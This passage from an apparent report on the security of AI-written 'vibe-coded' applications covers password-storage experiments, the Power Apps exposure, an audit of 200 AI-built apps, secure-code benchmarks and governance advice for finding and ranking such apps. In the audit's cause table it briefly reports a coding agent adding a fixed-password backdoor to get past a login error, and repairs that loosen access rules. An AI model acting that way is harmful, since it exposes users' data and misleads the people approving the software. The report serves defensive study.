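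None of the ten students in the second group protected the passwords at all. Five of them were using a framework with a ready-made component for secure storage but did not use it. One of these five had rated their own security knowledge at 23 out of 28, tied for the highest rating in the study. Of the ten students who had been told, four reached six points, three used weaker protection and three used none.

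The students had no real passwords to protect. Across this experiment and a second one with 20 more students, 28 did not store passwords securely, and 15 of those 28 said they would have done so for a real employer. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, therefore hired freelancers online while posing as a start-up whose developer had left. They asked the freelancers to write the registration step for a sports photo-sharing site, and 43 delivered working code. Most had at least two years of programming experience. Again, the researchers asked only some of them for secure storage. Excluding one freelancer who suspected a study left 21 in each group.

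| First version delivered | People | Some one-way protection | Six points or more out of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, not told | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Students, told | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Freelancers, not told | 21 | 4 | 2 |
| Freelancers, told | 21 | 13 | 5 |

Asking for security made a large difference in both studies, but it was far from enough. Freelancers offered €200 did somewhat better than those offered €100, but the difference was not statistically significant. The groups were small, and freelancers from one website don't represent all programmers.

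Many freelancers thought the client should have mentioned security in the task description, and one asked for another €20 to add it. The client might have assumed that a professional would include it anyway. The same misunderstanding can arise when a builder relies on the AI to handle security and the AI does only what the builder asked.

The researchers also played a client who knows nothing about security. If a freelancer delivered readable passwords, they asked him to store them securely, then accepted anything that looked scrambled. Of the 18 freelancers who got this request, 12 switched to a hash, often an outdated one. The other six chose reversible methods. Some used Base64, which rewrites text in a different set of characters and which anybody can undo. Others used encryption, which requires the program to keep a key. Eight more freelancers had used reversible methods from the start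 and got no request, because the passwords looked scrambled. A client judging by appearance would therefore have accepted all 43 final versions, 14 of which did not protect the passwords properly. Likewise, an approver who sees gibberish on a screen or in a database table cannot tell from that whether the passwords are protected.

Asking the person who built the software does not help much either. Thirty freelancers said they stored passwords securely even without being told to, but 14 of them had first delivered insecure code. In *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021), developers who stored passwords insecurely believed they were following best practice. In Wijayarathna and Arachchilage's *Am I Responsible for End-User's Security?* (2018), 40 programmers each received a security task, and 30 of them afterwards accepted at least part of the responsibility for users' security,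 so indifference does not explain the problem well. Most had not tested their solution, however, because they lacked the knowledge or the time.

### The Power Apps exposure of 2021

The closest precedent for today's applications involved Microsoft Power Apps, a service for making business applications with little or no programming. Its portals product let an organisation publish a public website that showed data from its tables. A builder could also turn on a feed that let other programs read a list. Access rules applied to the feed only if a separate setting, table permissions, was on, and it was off by default. Without it, anyone who found the feed's address could download the list without logging in.

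In May 2021 an analyst at the security company UpGuard found such a list containing personal data, and the company searched for more. It notified 47 organisations whose portals worked as their owners wanted but had exposed a total of 38 million records. The organisations included American Airlines, the transport company J.B. Hunt, and public bodies in Indiana, Maryland and New York City. The exposed data included records from Covid-19 contact tracing, vaccination appointments and job applicants' social security numbers.

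Microsoft's own portals were on the list, so ignorance of the product can't be the whole explanation. Microsoft's documentation also warned that feeds without table permissions were open to anonymous visitors. When UpGuard reported the problem in June, Microsoft closed the case within days, saying correctly that the product was behaving as designed. But the security protected data only if the builder knew to switch it on, as with the password component that none of the uninstructed students used.

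Microsoft later changed the default so that new portals applied table permissions unless somebody turned them off. It also released a tool that let owners check existing portals for lists open to anonymous visitors. Unlike the documentation, the new default protected people who had never heard of the setting.

The precedent is less encouraging for software that an AI writes from scratch. Microsoft could change one setting for every new portal, but where each application has its own permission code, a company would have to find and correct the gap in every application separately. Where many applications share a ready-made back end, the supplier can still protect new ones by changing its defaults, as Microsoft did.

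### How vibe coders check their work

The habits that Ko and colleagues described in 2011 reappear in accounts of vibe coding. For *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe reviewed 101 blog posts, articles and other informal sources and extracted 518 passages about what people did and thought while vibe coding. Of these, 132 described how people checked the result.

| How people checked | Share of 132 passages |
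|---|---|
| Skipped testing and review | 36% |
| Tested or edited by hand | 29% |
| Trusted the code without checking | 18% |
| Handed the checking back to the AI | 10% |
| Pasted errors back in and asked for a fix | 5% |
| Ran it to see whether it worked | 2% |
| Tried to check but got confused | 1% |

These percentages count passages, and one author can supply several, so they don't show how common each habit is. The researchers also included only sources with signs of vibe coding, such as minimal testing or accepting code as it came, and excluded experienced developers who reviewed everything carefully, which was bound to produce a lot of skipped checks. The review is more useful for showing which habits exist and how people justify them.

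The usual justification is speed, which accounted for 62% of the passages about motives. Most people also knew they were giving something up, and in 68% of the passages about quality they described the code as fast but flawed. An approver faces a slightly different problem here than with the spreadsheet authors, who thought their work was correct. A vibe coder may freely admit that the code is imperfect and still not know that the customer list is open to everyone, because "imperfect" suggests untidy code or an occasional crash.

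Fawzy and colleagues see a divide between experienced developers, who could add tests and repair faults, and people without that background, who got stuck when something broke. Two studies they summarise help to explain why. Feldman and Anderson found that people who weren't software developers could produce basic programs with AI but struggled to state clearly what they wanted and to tell whether the result was correct. Zi and colleagues found that students in a first programming course, which builders have usually not taken, succeeded at only 32.5% of tasks that tested whether they understood AI-written code.

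The builder can't check the software herself, so it is sensible to ask the AI to do it. This works best for faults that produce a symptom she can report. If she only asks whether the portal is secure, she depends on the AI to identify the rule that neither of them has mentioned, and she can't judge its answer any better than the start-up's client could judge a column of scrambled text.

### How AI could supply the missing requirement

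The password experiments also showed that a single sentence about security raised the share of freelancers who protected passwords from 4 in 21 to 13 in 21. When Naiakshina and colleagues ran a trial of their student experiment, some participants who had not been told about security went back to fix their code after reading questions about password storage in the final questionnaire, so they had the skill and needed only a reminder. A human client has to remember to give that reminder each time, but the maker of a coding agent can build it into the agent once for every builder.

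Builders don't have the security skills, but the AI may, and for password storage that could be enough. The accepted method is the same for a bakery and a bank, so the AI can use it without asking anyone.

Access rules are harder because they depend partly on things only the builder knows. Suppose a hotel that buys ovens from the assistant's firm has three employees with logins. Perhaps all three should see the hotel's repair requests, or perhaps only the manager should see the ones with prices. An AI can recognise that a rule is needed and safely assume that an unrelated hotel should see none of the requests, but it has to ask the assistant which employees should see them. She can answer easily because the question is about her customers, not her code.

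Research on spreadsheets suggests how to ask. Ko and colleagues describe a technique called surprise-explain-reward, in which software shows the user something unexpected, explains it on request and rewards the user for acting on it. In one experiment with this technique, people who had never heard of assertions (statements of the values a cell may take) entered many of them, and their spreadsheets were more correct. An agent could apply the same principle by opening the portal as one customer and showing the assistant another customer's request. The missing rule would then appear as something wrong on the screen, a kind of problem she already knows how to deal with.

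People may click through the questions just to get rid of them, as users of such spreadsheet tools could mark every cell correct without looking. The tools still helped in laboratory studies, but the participants were not under pressure from waiting customers. An agent that asks twenty questions before showing anything will also lose builders who chose it for speed.

The gaps in permission checks that Deng and colleagues found suggest that the AI systems behind those applications often did not supply these rules. Even with clear instructions, 8 of 21 freelancers failed to protect the passwords, which is a reason to check the finished application even when the AI has raised security.

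## How many vulnerabilities AI-written software has contained

Deng and colleagues found the gaps in permission checks in an audit that is also the most detailed count so far of vulnerabilities in AI-written applications that people have put online. Applications aren't labelled as vibe-coded, so the researchers searched for traces that the tools leave behind. Claude Code keeps its settings in a folder called .claude, and Lovable puts its name in the hidden description of its web pages. They found 74,800 projects with these traces on GitHub, a site where many programmers publish their code.

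The researchers removed tutorials and projects with almost no documentation or fewer than 500 lines, which left 38,078 projects. GitHub keeps a history of every change to a project, and AI tools often sign the changes they make. The researchers then kept only projects in which AI had made the first change and had signed at least 90% of all changes and 90% of all lines. Of the 9,041 applications that remained, 984 were web applications with a working public address.

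The researchers drew 200 of these 984 applications at random. AI auditors flagged possible vulnerabilities, and the researchers counted one only if two of them agreed that an attacker could exploit it. They found 1,186 vulnerabilities in 182 of the 200 applications. The median among those 182 was six, and about a tenth had twelve or more.

Of the vulnerabilities, 18.5% were rated critical and 47.3% high, so 65.8% were serious, or about four per application. Another 9.4% were rated low. One application, a healthcare provider's platform, exposed a large amount of customer information and had a second flaw that gave an attacker full control of its server.

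| OWASP class | Vulnerabilities | Applications affected |
|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | 339 | 64.0% |
| Injection | 199 | 54.0% |
| Authentication failures | 176 | 51.5% |
| Cryptographic failures | 112 | 36.5% |
| Security misconfiguration | 108 | 36.5% |
| Software supply chain failures | 73 | 28.0% |
| Security logging and alerting failures | 64 | 28.5% |
| Insecure design | 62 | 25.0% |
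| Mishandling of exceptional conditions | 41 | 16.0% |
| Software or data integrity failures | 12 | 6.0% |

Broken access control also had the largest number of critical vulnerabilities. Of its 339 cases, 268 were of critical or high severity. Of all 339, 77% were in the server's code, which a builder never sees while trying out the application. None of the logging failures was critical.

### Vulnerabilities by size of application

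| Lines of code | Applications | Vulnerabilities per application | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5,000 | 15 | 2.13 | 0.85 |
| 5,000 to 8,000 | 78 | 4.31 | 0.67 |
| 8,000 to 20,000 | 83 | 6.28 | 0.53 |
| Over 20,000 | 24 | 12.38 | 0.22 |
| All | 200 | 5.93 | 0.41 |

Larger applications had more vulnerabilities but fewer per thousand lines of code. The density for the smallest group is uncertain because its 15 applications had only 32 vulnerabilities in total. Even if vulnerabilities occurred independently, that count would be consistent with a true density of about 0.6 to 1.2 per thousand lines, a range that includes the next group's 0.67. The drop in density across the three larger groups is based on much more data. Some of that drop may have occurred because reviewers can overlook more in a long program, and some because large applications contain many lines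 that only arrange things on the screen.

The number of vulnerabilities per application is more useful to an approver than their density. Applications in the smallest size group averaged two, and one can be enough to expose a customer list. The audit excluded tools of under 500 lines, which many builders probably make.

### How the vulnerabilities got into the code

For each vulnerability, two of the researchers read the faulty code, the comments around it and the change history, and independently described how it had arisen. They then merged their descriptions into eight causes.

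| Cause | Share of the 1,186 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden security rules: a necessary protection that nobody asked for | 55.5% | A page displays text from another service unfiltered, so an attacker can plant a script that runs in visitors' browsers |
| Demo-oriented design | 14.7% | The application keeps access tokens in the browser in Base64, which a comment in the code describes as good enough for a demonstration |
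| Incomplete change propagation | 9.3% | The agent adds a key check for new functions and leaves 11 older ones open |
| Side effects of fixing a function | 8.4% | To get round a login error, the agent adds a second way in with a fixed password |
| Security that depends on the user | 6.1% | The agent expects the user to keep database backups out of the public project, and the user publishes them |
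| Forgotten obligations | 4.2% | A note says to add the password check later, and the application goes live without it |
| Hallucination | 1.1% | The code calls an encryption function that does not exist, and the application carries on without encryption |
| Insecure instructions | 0.8% | Written instructions tell the agent to disguise a secret by shifting its letters and then publish it |

More than half of the vulnerabilities were therefore omissions like the one in the assistant's portal. However, the label "hidden security rules" covers any protection that safe software needs but the request left out, so it probably includes many cases that had no more specific explanation. A project's history rarely includes what the person typed to the agent, so the researchers could recognise an insecure instruction only if somebody had stored it with the code. The true share of vulnerabilities caused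 by such instructions must be higher than 0.8%.

Another 260 vulnerabilities, or 22%, arose as applications changed, because protection covered only part of the code, a repair weakened it, or a postponed task was never done. Repairs caused 100 of them, which confirms that fixing complaints can loosen access rules. Most of those 100 were access control failures, and 77% were critical or high severity. Postponed tasks caused fewer vulnerabilities, but 90% of those were critical or high severity, because the postponed task was often the login or permission check itself.

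### How far the 91% applies

All 200 applications had public code, unlike most companies' internal software. The researchers found them through traces left by only two tools. The results were similar for both groups of applications, though, and much the same classes of vulnerability and causes ranked highest.

The method identifies who wrote the code but not who gave the instructions, which is a bigger problem for anyone overseeing non-expert builders. Programmers use Claude Code too, so some of the 200 applications may be their side projects. Applications by people without training could be worse, or they could be simpler and so have fewer flaws. The study also has no matched group of applications written by people, so the 91% figure cannot show whether AI made things worse.

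The share of applications found to be faulty also depends on how thoroughly they are checked, as it did with spreadsheets. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study that found exploitable vulnerabilities in at least 11% of 2,500 websites written by GPT-4. It also describes a test in which an automatic scanner found a particular weakness in 18% of a set of AI-written samples, while people who read the same samples found it in 74%. Deng and colleagues were thorough, as two outside researchers who audited 20 of their projects without seeing the results found nothing new.

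Public vulnerability records are a poor substitute for an audit because they greatly understate how many AI-written applications are vulnerable. The CVE catalogue, which gives each publicly known vulnerability a number, has an entry for Lovable, CVE-2025-48757, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Databases behind Lovable-generated sites had insufficient row-level security, so attackers could reach users' data without logging in. This single entry covers an unknown number of sites, and a portal that one firm runs for its own customers will seldom get an entry at all. Escape, which sells security testing, advertises that it discovered over 2,000 high-impact vulnerabilities in applications from vibe-coding platforms, but that total doesn't show how common they are without the number of applications tested.

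### Testing whether code that works is also safe

Benchmarks measure something different from an audit. Researchers give AI systems a fixed set of programming tasks and run two kinds of test on each result. Functional tests check whether the program does what the task asked, and security tests check whether an attack on it succeeds. If a share *w* of the solutions work and a share *s* both work and withstand the attack, the share of working solutions that are vulnerable is

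1 − *s* / *w*

In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called SusVibes from 186 features of open-source Python projects. Programmers had originally written each feature with a vulnerability that was later fixed. The researchers took the version before the fix, deleted the feature and had an agent rewrite it from a description that left out the security problem. They also gave the agents a general reminder to consider security.

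The open-source coding agent SWE-agent, running the model Claude 4 Sonnet, solved more tasks than any other combination of agent and model. It produced working code for 57.0% of the tasks and code that was both working and secure for 11.8%, so 79% of its working solutions were vulnerable. One vulnerable solution rebuilt the password check in Django, a common toolkit for websites. The check accepted correct passwords and rejected wrong ones, but it answered faster for some existing accounts than for names that did not exist. An attacker could use the difference to identify real accounts.

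This 79% cannot be compared with the 91% from the audit. Every SusVibes task contains an opportunity to make a security mistake that a programmer once made, and 79% is how often an agent made that mistake when it produced working code. The 91% is the share of whole applications with at least one vulnerability, however many such opportunities each contained.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) turned 150 real, public vulnerabilities in seven programming languages into 450 coding tasks. Each vulnerability had three tasks, which were to fill in a function, write a whole file and rebuild a larger part of the project. None of the task descriptions mentioned security. Six leading agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but the highest share of code that was both working and secure was only 25.1%, from Claude Fable 5. Adding a one-sentence request for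 security raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of working and secure code from 24.7% to 46.2%. The researchers chose the vulnerabilities partly for difficulty, so agents should do better on ordinary requests.

The results by type of weakness are more useful to an approver. The agents wrote working and secure code in 34% of attempts when the danger was a memory error, such as reading past the end of a list, 18% when it was access control, and under 1% when the program had to withhold information. Wu and colleagues explain that a good programmer includes a memory check anyway, but the code doesn't show which data a visitor may see. Deng and colleagues' hidden security rules are often of this second kind.

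An agent's own tests can miss security holes. In one task, Kimi K3 rebuilt the part of a Java application that imports files. It wrote 33 checks of its own and used them to find and fix a bug. Its code then passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it used a standard component in a mode that carries out instructions hidden in an uploaded file. Two other agents used the same component in its safe mode.

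*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) contains the tasks closest to the assistant's portal. Each of its 392 tasks asks for a complete back end, which the researchers first test and then attack. In the original results, attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs. The newest figures, in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), come from 28 scenarios that did not mention security. Over three runs, 70% of the working back ends withstood every attack (17 of 26, 16 of 23 and 18 of 24). That is much better than on the other benchmarks, probably because the *BaxBench* tasks were not built from features that programmers had already got wrong. With so few scenarios, the improvement since 2025 is uncertain.

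Veracode, which sells security scanning, tests models without the tools that would let them run and correct their code. For its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), it tested 11 new models on 80 tasks. Across all the models tested since the programme began, the average security pass rate is 56%. Averages by type of weakness range from 87% for choosing sound encryption to 12% for preventing log injection, in which an attacker forges entries in the application's records. The average is 83% for preventing injection into database queries and 15% for preventing cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a script in a page that others open. The overall average therefore depends heavily on which weaknesses a tester includes.

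### Whether newer models write safer code

In 2021, Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, an early AI programming assistant, on security-sensitive tasks and found that about 40% of the code it wrote was vulnerable. Models have since become much better at programming, but researchers disagree about how much the security of their code has improved.

Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) found that the average security pass rate had barely changed since the previous year's report. GPT-5.5 had the best result, 68%, and six of the 11 new models scored between 50% and 53%. Models specialised in programming did no better than general ones, and large models did only slightly better than small ones. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, averaged 56%, compared with 51% for the rest.

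Endor Labs, another security vendor, has contrary evidence. Its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (2026) extends SusVibes to 200 tasks and ranks combinations of a coding agent and a model. Endor Labs excludes solutions that it judges the model to have remembered from its training data. The table below lists each agent's models in the order they were tested, with the last two from September 2026.

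| Agent and model | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 20% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 32% |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | 21.8% | 35% |
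| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 62.6% | 22.4% | 36% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |

In Claude Code, the share of working code that is secure has more than tripled. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) describes the two September results as a jump from roughly 30% to roughly 42%. That is right for GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, but Opus 5 had already reached 44%. Fable 5.1 overtook Opus 5 by getting more code to work, and its working solutions were about as likely to be secure. It produced 156 working solutions, and a reviewer would have to read all of them to find the 67 that were secure.

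Compagna (2026) reports in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* that Opus 5 would rank ahead of Fable 5.1, with 46.4% against 41.3%, if remembered solutions counted. The lower figures, which exclude those solutions, are a better guide for a new portal, because nobody has published a fix for it that a model could have learned. Results also vary with the coding agent. Endor Labs found that Fable 5 reached 29% in Cursor and 19.6% in Claude Code.

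Santos de Moura and colleagues tested 32 models from seven makers, covering three generations from each maker. Every model attempted each of 119 short programming tasks 100 times, producing 380,800 programs in total, and the researchers ran each program on an input designed to attack it. In every family, the newest model wrote more programs that were both working and secure than the first model did, but it still wrote some that worked and were insecure.

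Whether Google's models have become better at writing secure software depends partly on the measure. Between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of programs that worked rose from 69% to 94%, and the share that worked and were secure rose from about 38% to 66%. The gap between the two shares narrowed only from about 31 points to 28, and by that measure the models made no significant progress. However, the vulnerable share of working programs fell from about 44% to 30%. This last measure is closest to an approver's situation, because she sees only applications that work.

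Security doesn't improve steadily within a model family either. OpenAI's cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna was less secure than the older GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weaknesses that the researchers examined closely. In one task, earlier models used a simple text search, while the newest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek used a more powerful method that an attacker can exploit to overload the server. In a small experiment by Deng and colleagues, the strongest of three GPT-5.6 models repeated old vulnerabilities about as often as the middle one.

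Successive models from one maker generally write safer code, but some do worse than their predecessors, and a buyer can't predict which. Veracode's flat average is consistent with this because it covers a changing mix of models from many makers. A new model is therefore a poor reason to skip checks that an application needed under the old one. Santos de Moura and colleagues advise developers to rerun security checks each time they change models.

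Some of the safety comes from ready-made components, regardless of which model writes the code. Santos de Moura and colleagues studied programs that check the signature on a login token, the digital pass a visitor receives after logging in. Of the working programs in the language Go, 73% checked it insecurely, against 4% in Python, where the usual library refuses to read a token unless the programmer names the accepted signing method. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, had two agents build the same web application and ran 33 attacks on the results. They concluded that the scores mostly reflected the framework, the ready-made foundation the agent built on.

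### Comparisons with code that people write

Nobody has audited AI-written applications and comparable human-written ones in the same way. Deng and colleagues list OWASP's figures beside their own but warn against comparing them, because the applications and the detection methods differ so much. Broken access control, for example, appeared in 3.7% of applications in OWASP's data and 64% of those in the audit.

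Benchmarks don't settle whether AI writes less secure code than people do. For SusVibes, Zhao and colleagues chose only tasks on which a programmer had originally introduced a vulnerability, so people would score zero. *SecureVibeBench*, with 105 tasks from 41 C and C++ projects, makes the comparison fairer by starting each agent from the code as it stood when a programmer introduced the vulnerability. It can show whether an agent repeats a person's mistake, but it still leaves out the many times people wrote secure code.

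The most direct comparison is a 2022 experiment by Perry and colleagues, which Jha and colleagues mention. People with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more confident that it was secure. The assistant was several generations behind today's agents, and it helped people who wrote code themselves, so the result may not apply to non-experts who build software with AI.

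Code that people write without review is a low standard for comparison. In the password experiment, most freelancers who received no security instructions did not properly protect the passwords. If the assistant's firm would otherwise have hired someone like them, its portal might have been no safer. But an unchecked portal would very probably be less secure than one built by a professional team with code review and a security test.

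AI-written software is also getting harder to compare with software written only by people. Veracode reports that AI now writes about half of all new code in organisations that have adopted AI programming tools, which means few recent professional applications are written entirely by people.

### Measured faults against the spreadsheet predictions

Spreadsheet error rates of 1% to 4% implied about 80 to 330 defects in an application of median length. Deng and colleagues found one vulnerability for about every 2,400 lines, or three to four in an application of that length. The two figures are compatible because a vulnerability is only one kind of defect. The estimate of 80 to 330 defects is still untested, because nobody has counted ordinary defects, such as a repair visit shown on the wrong day, in the same applications. Professional software of the same length would have about 8 to 17 defects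 of all kinds after thorough testing. The audited applications probably had more than that, unless ordinary defects are rare in AI-written code.

Vulnerabilities were unevenly spread, as predicted, though less so than errors in spreadsheets. Of the 200 applications, 18 had no vulnerabilities, compared with the three or so expected if vulnerabilities had occurred independently at the average rate for each size group. This may be because some applications had no login or stored nothing worth protecting. No small group of applications contained most of the vulnerabilities, whereas two workbooks contained more than half of all the errors in the Dartmouth group's audit. The median and mean number of vulnerabilities in a faulty application were close, at 6 and 6.5, which fits the idea that a few AI models make similar mistakes for everybody.

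Mistakes also spread within an application. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tested agents that added functions to existing back ends. Compared with starting from nothing, the agents wrote less secure code when the existing functions were insecure and more secure code when they were secure. If the portal's first page lacks a permission check, the next page is therefore more likely to lack one too.

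As predicted, most of the vulnerabilities were omissions. Hidden security rules alone account for 55.5% of the vulnerabilities, while invented technical details, the closest category to slips, account for only 1.1%. However, a security audit looks mainly for missing protection, so omissions are probably a smaller share of all defects than of vulnerabilities. Contrary to hopes, the AI often failed to add permission rules that the builder forgot.

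Nobody has yet tested the prediction about confidence directly by asking builders to guess how many vulnerabilities their application contains and then auditing it. Santos de Moura and colleagues do cite research finding that novices in particular overestimate how reliable AI output is and spend less time checking it, which agrees with the spreadsheet experiments.

The high share of serious vulnerabilities is consistent with the expectation that many defects do no harm, because the researchers counted only faults that an attacker could exploit, which excludes most harmless ones. They rated the faults by what an attacker could do with them and did not establish whether anyone had done it.

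## Finding the applications, ranking them and naming an owner

Deng and colleagues could audit their 200 applications because the code was public and the tools had left traces in it. But the sales assistant's portal runs on another company's computers, her employer has no copy of the code, and unless she has mentioned the portal, nobody who could check it knows it exists.

A company's usual rules don't catch such an application either. According to the security specialist Zeltser, they are based on the assumption that somebody vetted the supplier, reviewed the code, maintains the software and manages the computers it runs on. None of this is true of the portal. The consultancy KPMG sees vibe coding as the latest form of shadow IT, meaning systems that staff use or build without the IT department's knowledge. When the official route is too slow, departments build their own tools, which used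 to be Excel models, macros and small databases.

### Where to look

No single record lists every application, so an employer has to combine several.

| Source | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in records | Staff who log in to a platform with a company account | Personal accounts |
| Expense claims and card statements | Paid subscriptions | Free plans |
| Network logs | Company computers that contact a platform | Home computers, and whatever the person built |
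| Platform administration pages | Projects in the company's own workspace | Projects in personal workspaces |
| Outside scans | Applications that strangers can open | Applications that no search engine lists |
| An amnesty for staff | Applications that left no record anywhere | Builders who distrust the offer or have left |

According to Okoone's *Traditional security programs overlook “vibe-coded” apps*, web filters and network logs show which employees visit a platform but not which applications they publish there. The company can still ask those employees what they built.

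An outside scan starts with the applications a stranger could find. Platforms usually host new applications on their own domains, so searching for a platform's domain along with the company's name or product names will turn up some of them. Certificate logs, which are public lists of the security certificates for web addresses, help find applications on the company's own domain.

In an amnesty, management promises not to discipline anyone for building an application if they register it by a certain date. The promise has to hold even if the application turns out to be dangerous, or nobody will register the next one. The wording of the request also matters, because the assistant doesn't think of her portal as shadow IT, but she will answer if someone asks whether she has made anything with an AI tool that colleagues or customers use.

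Comparing two sources gives a rough idea of how many applications are still missing. If one source finds *a* applications, another finds *b*, and *m* are on both lists, the estimated total is

*a* × *b* / *m*

Suppose an amnesty brings in 40 applications and sign-in records lead to 30, with 20 on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60, and the company has found 50, so about ten are missing. The formula assumes the two sources are independent. Staff who use a company account are probably also more willing to register, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

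### What an outside scan found in May 2026

The Israeli security company Red Access came across exposed applications while looking into unauthorised AI use for its customers. It searched Google and Bing for addresses on the domains of Lovable, Replit, Base44 (an app-building platform owned by Wix) and the hosting service Netlify, and counted 380,000 publicly accessible assets.

Reports differ on how many of these exposed sensitive data. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports about 5,000 containing sensitive corporate data. The Hacker News' *What 2,000 Exposed Vibe-Coded Apps Reveal* (2026), which draws on Red Access's own report, gives 5,000 as the number of assets that looked corporate, of which more than 2,000 held sensitive data. PPC Land's *Vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data* (2026), an account of WIRED's story on the scan, also reports close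 to 2,000 with apparently private data. The lower figure is safer to quote, and is about 0.5% of all the assets and 40% of those that looked corporate.

Neither percentage is the chance that a company's next application will leak. Many of the 380,000 were presumably meant to be public, and the search could not find applications that require a login. It also missed those on customers' own domains, and Red Access's chief executive, Dor Zvi, expects there are thousands more of these.

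Axios checked several of the exposed applications independently:

- a shipping company's list of which vessels were due at which ports
- a health company's internal application on clinical trials across the UK
- a British cabinet supplier's customer service conversations, with nothing blacked out
- internal financial information from a Brazilian bank

Red Access also reported finding summaries of conversations between doctors and patients at a hospital. Zvi told WIRED that a small number of applications would have let a stranger become an administrator and, in some cases, remove the other administrators.

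The platforms that replied did not deny that people could open the applications. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that public applications are supposed to be accessible and that users can change the setting with one click. He also complained that Red Access had given the company only 24 hours and no list of affected users. Lovable and Wix said that the report contained no addresses they could investigate. Wix added that the owners of two applications had made them public on purpose, and that it is easy to fabricate an application that seems to hold real data. Netlify did not respond.

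WIRED could not be certain that the data it saw was as real or as sensitive as it looked. Red Access says the apparent owners of a few dozen applications confirmed the exposure when it contacted them, and it showed WIRED anonymised messages in which Base44 users thanked it for the warning. The scan is therefore good evidence that real organisations expose data in this way, but much weaker evidence of how many do, because the total of 2,000 depends on Red Access's judgment of what looked genuine.

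An employer that searches for its own name may also find phishing sites that imitate it. Red Access found phishing sites on Lovable's domain that imitated Bank of America, FedEx and other well-known companies.

### How finance departments control spreadsheets

Finance departments faced the same problem with spreadsheets long before vibe coding, and banks call programs that staff build for themselves end-user computing applications. The usual practice starts with an inventory of every spreadsheet that feeds a reported figure or an important decision, listing its purpose, location and the systems it exchanges data with. Each spreadsheet has a named owner, who answers for its results and hands it over before leaving. Someone then assigns it to a tier based on what depends on it. The most important spreadsheets also get change control, which means staff keep a protected master copy, record every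 change and have a second person test each change before it goes into the master.

Two sets of rules did much to spread this practice. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, requires managers of companies listed in the United States to report every year on whether their controls over financial reporting work. Auditors therefore began asking about the spreadsheets behind the accounts. In 2013 the Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervisors, told the largest banks to have policies for end-user computing wherever they rely on spreadsheets to report risk.

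The evidence that these controls reduce errors is weak. The best of it comes from the consulting company with five clean workbooks, but nobody has described its methods. Thorne and Collins class only 10 of their 121 spreadsheet failures as governance failures, such as uncontrolled files or dependence on one person. That undercounts missing controls because they put each case in a single category, so a wrong formula in an uncontrolled workbook counts as a formula error.

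Some of their cases also show controls failing. JPMorgan lost about $6 billion in 2012 on trades whose risk a model had understated, partly because it divided by a sum instead of an average. The bank had an approval process for models, but its own inquiry found that staff had approved this one under pressure and kept it running by copying and pasting. At Allfirst, an American bank, a trader hid $691 million in losses for four years after persuading a supervisor that nobody needed to reconcile his paperwork. Approving an application because its launch date is close provides no protection.

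Still, the practice is worth copying, because a company can't inspect software it hasn't listed, and naming an owner gives it somebody to ask. The owner doesn't have to be the builder. For the portal, the head of the repair department is a better choice than the assistant, since she can assign someone to maintain it and will still be responsible if the assistant leaves.

The same rule can cover the portal's secrets. TECHNATION's *Cyber Intelligence Quarterly Briefing* (2026), from a Canadian industry association, recommends naming a human owner for every key, token and service account, and revoking any for which no owner can be named. An employer could also require a named owner for every application and shut down those without one, after a warning period in which users can object.

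### Four questions that set the tier

The damage a faulty application can do depends mostly on the importance of what relies on it and little on its size, as with the spreadsheet failures. Security companies rank applications on similar grounds. Kaspersky's *How to mitigate vibe-coding risks* gives priority to applications that outsiders can reach over a network, that process valuable data or that run on computers attackers could use. For example, it treats an online shop's loyalty programme as far riskier than a static three-page website.

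An approver can rank an application by asking what data it holds, what it can change, which decisions depend on it and who can access it. Three of the answers get a score.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What data does it hold? | Nothing confidential | Internal business information, names and contact details | Health, bank or identity data, or secrets that open other important systems |
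| What can it change? | Nothing, it only displays | Records that staff can restore | Money, contracts, access rights, or anything hard to undo |
| Which decisions rest on it? | None of consequence | Routine decisions that somebody would notice going wrong | Payments, safety, hiring, tax or published accounts |

The tier is the highest of the three scores, not their average, because a program that holds little data and supports no decisions can still empty a bank account. Reach then raises the tier from 2 to 3 if people outside the organisation can open the application. Tier 1 applications, such as a public page with opening hours, stay in tier 1. The cut-offs are a matter of judgment, and a hospital would set them differently from a catering supplier.

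Suppose the assistant's firm has three applications to rank. The first is an internal dashboard that counts open repair requests by region and helps a manager plan the engineers' week. The second is the customer portal. The third is a 40-line script that reads approved invoices every Friday and sends the payments to the bank.

| Application | Data | Change | Decisions | Outsiders can reach it | Tier |
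|---|---|---|---|---|---|
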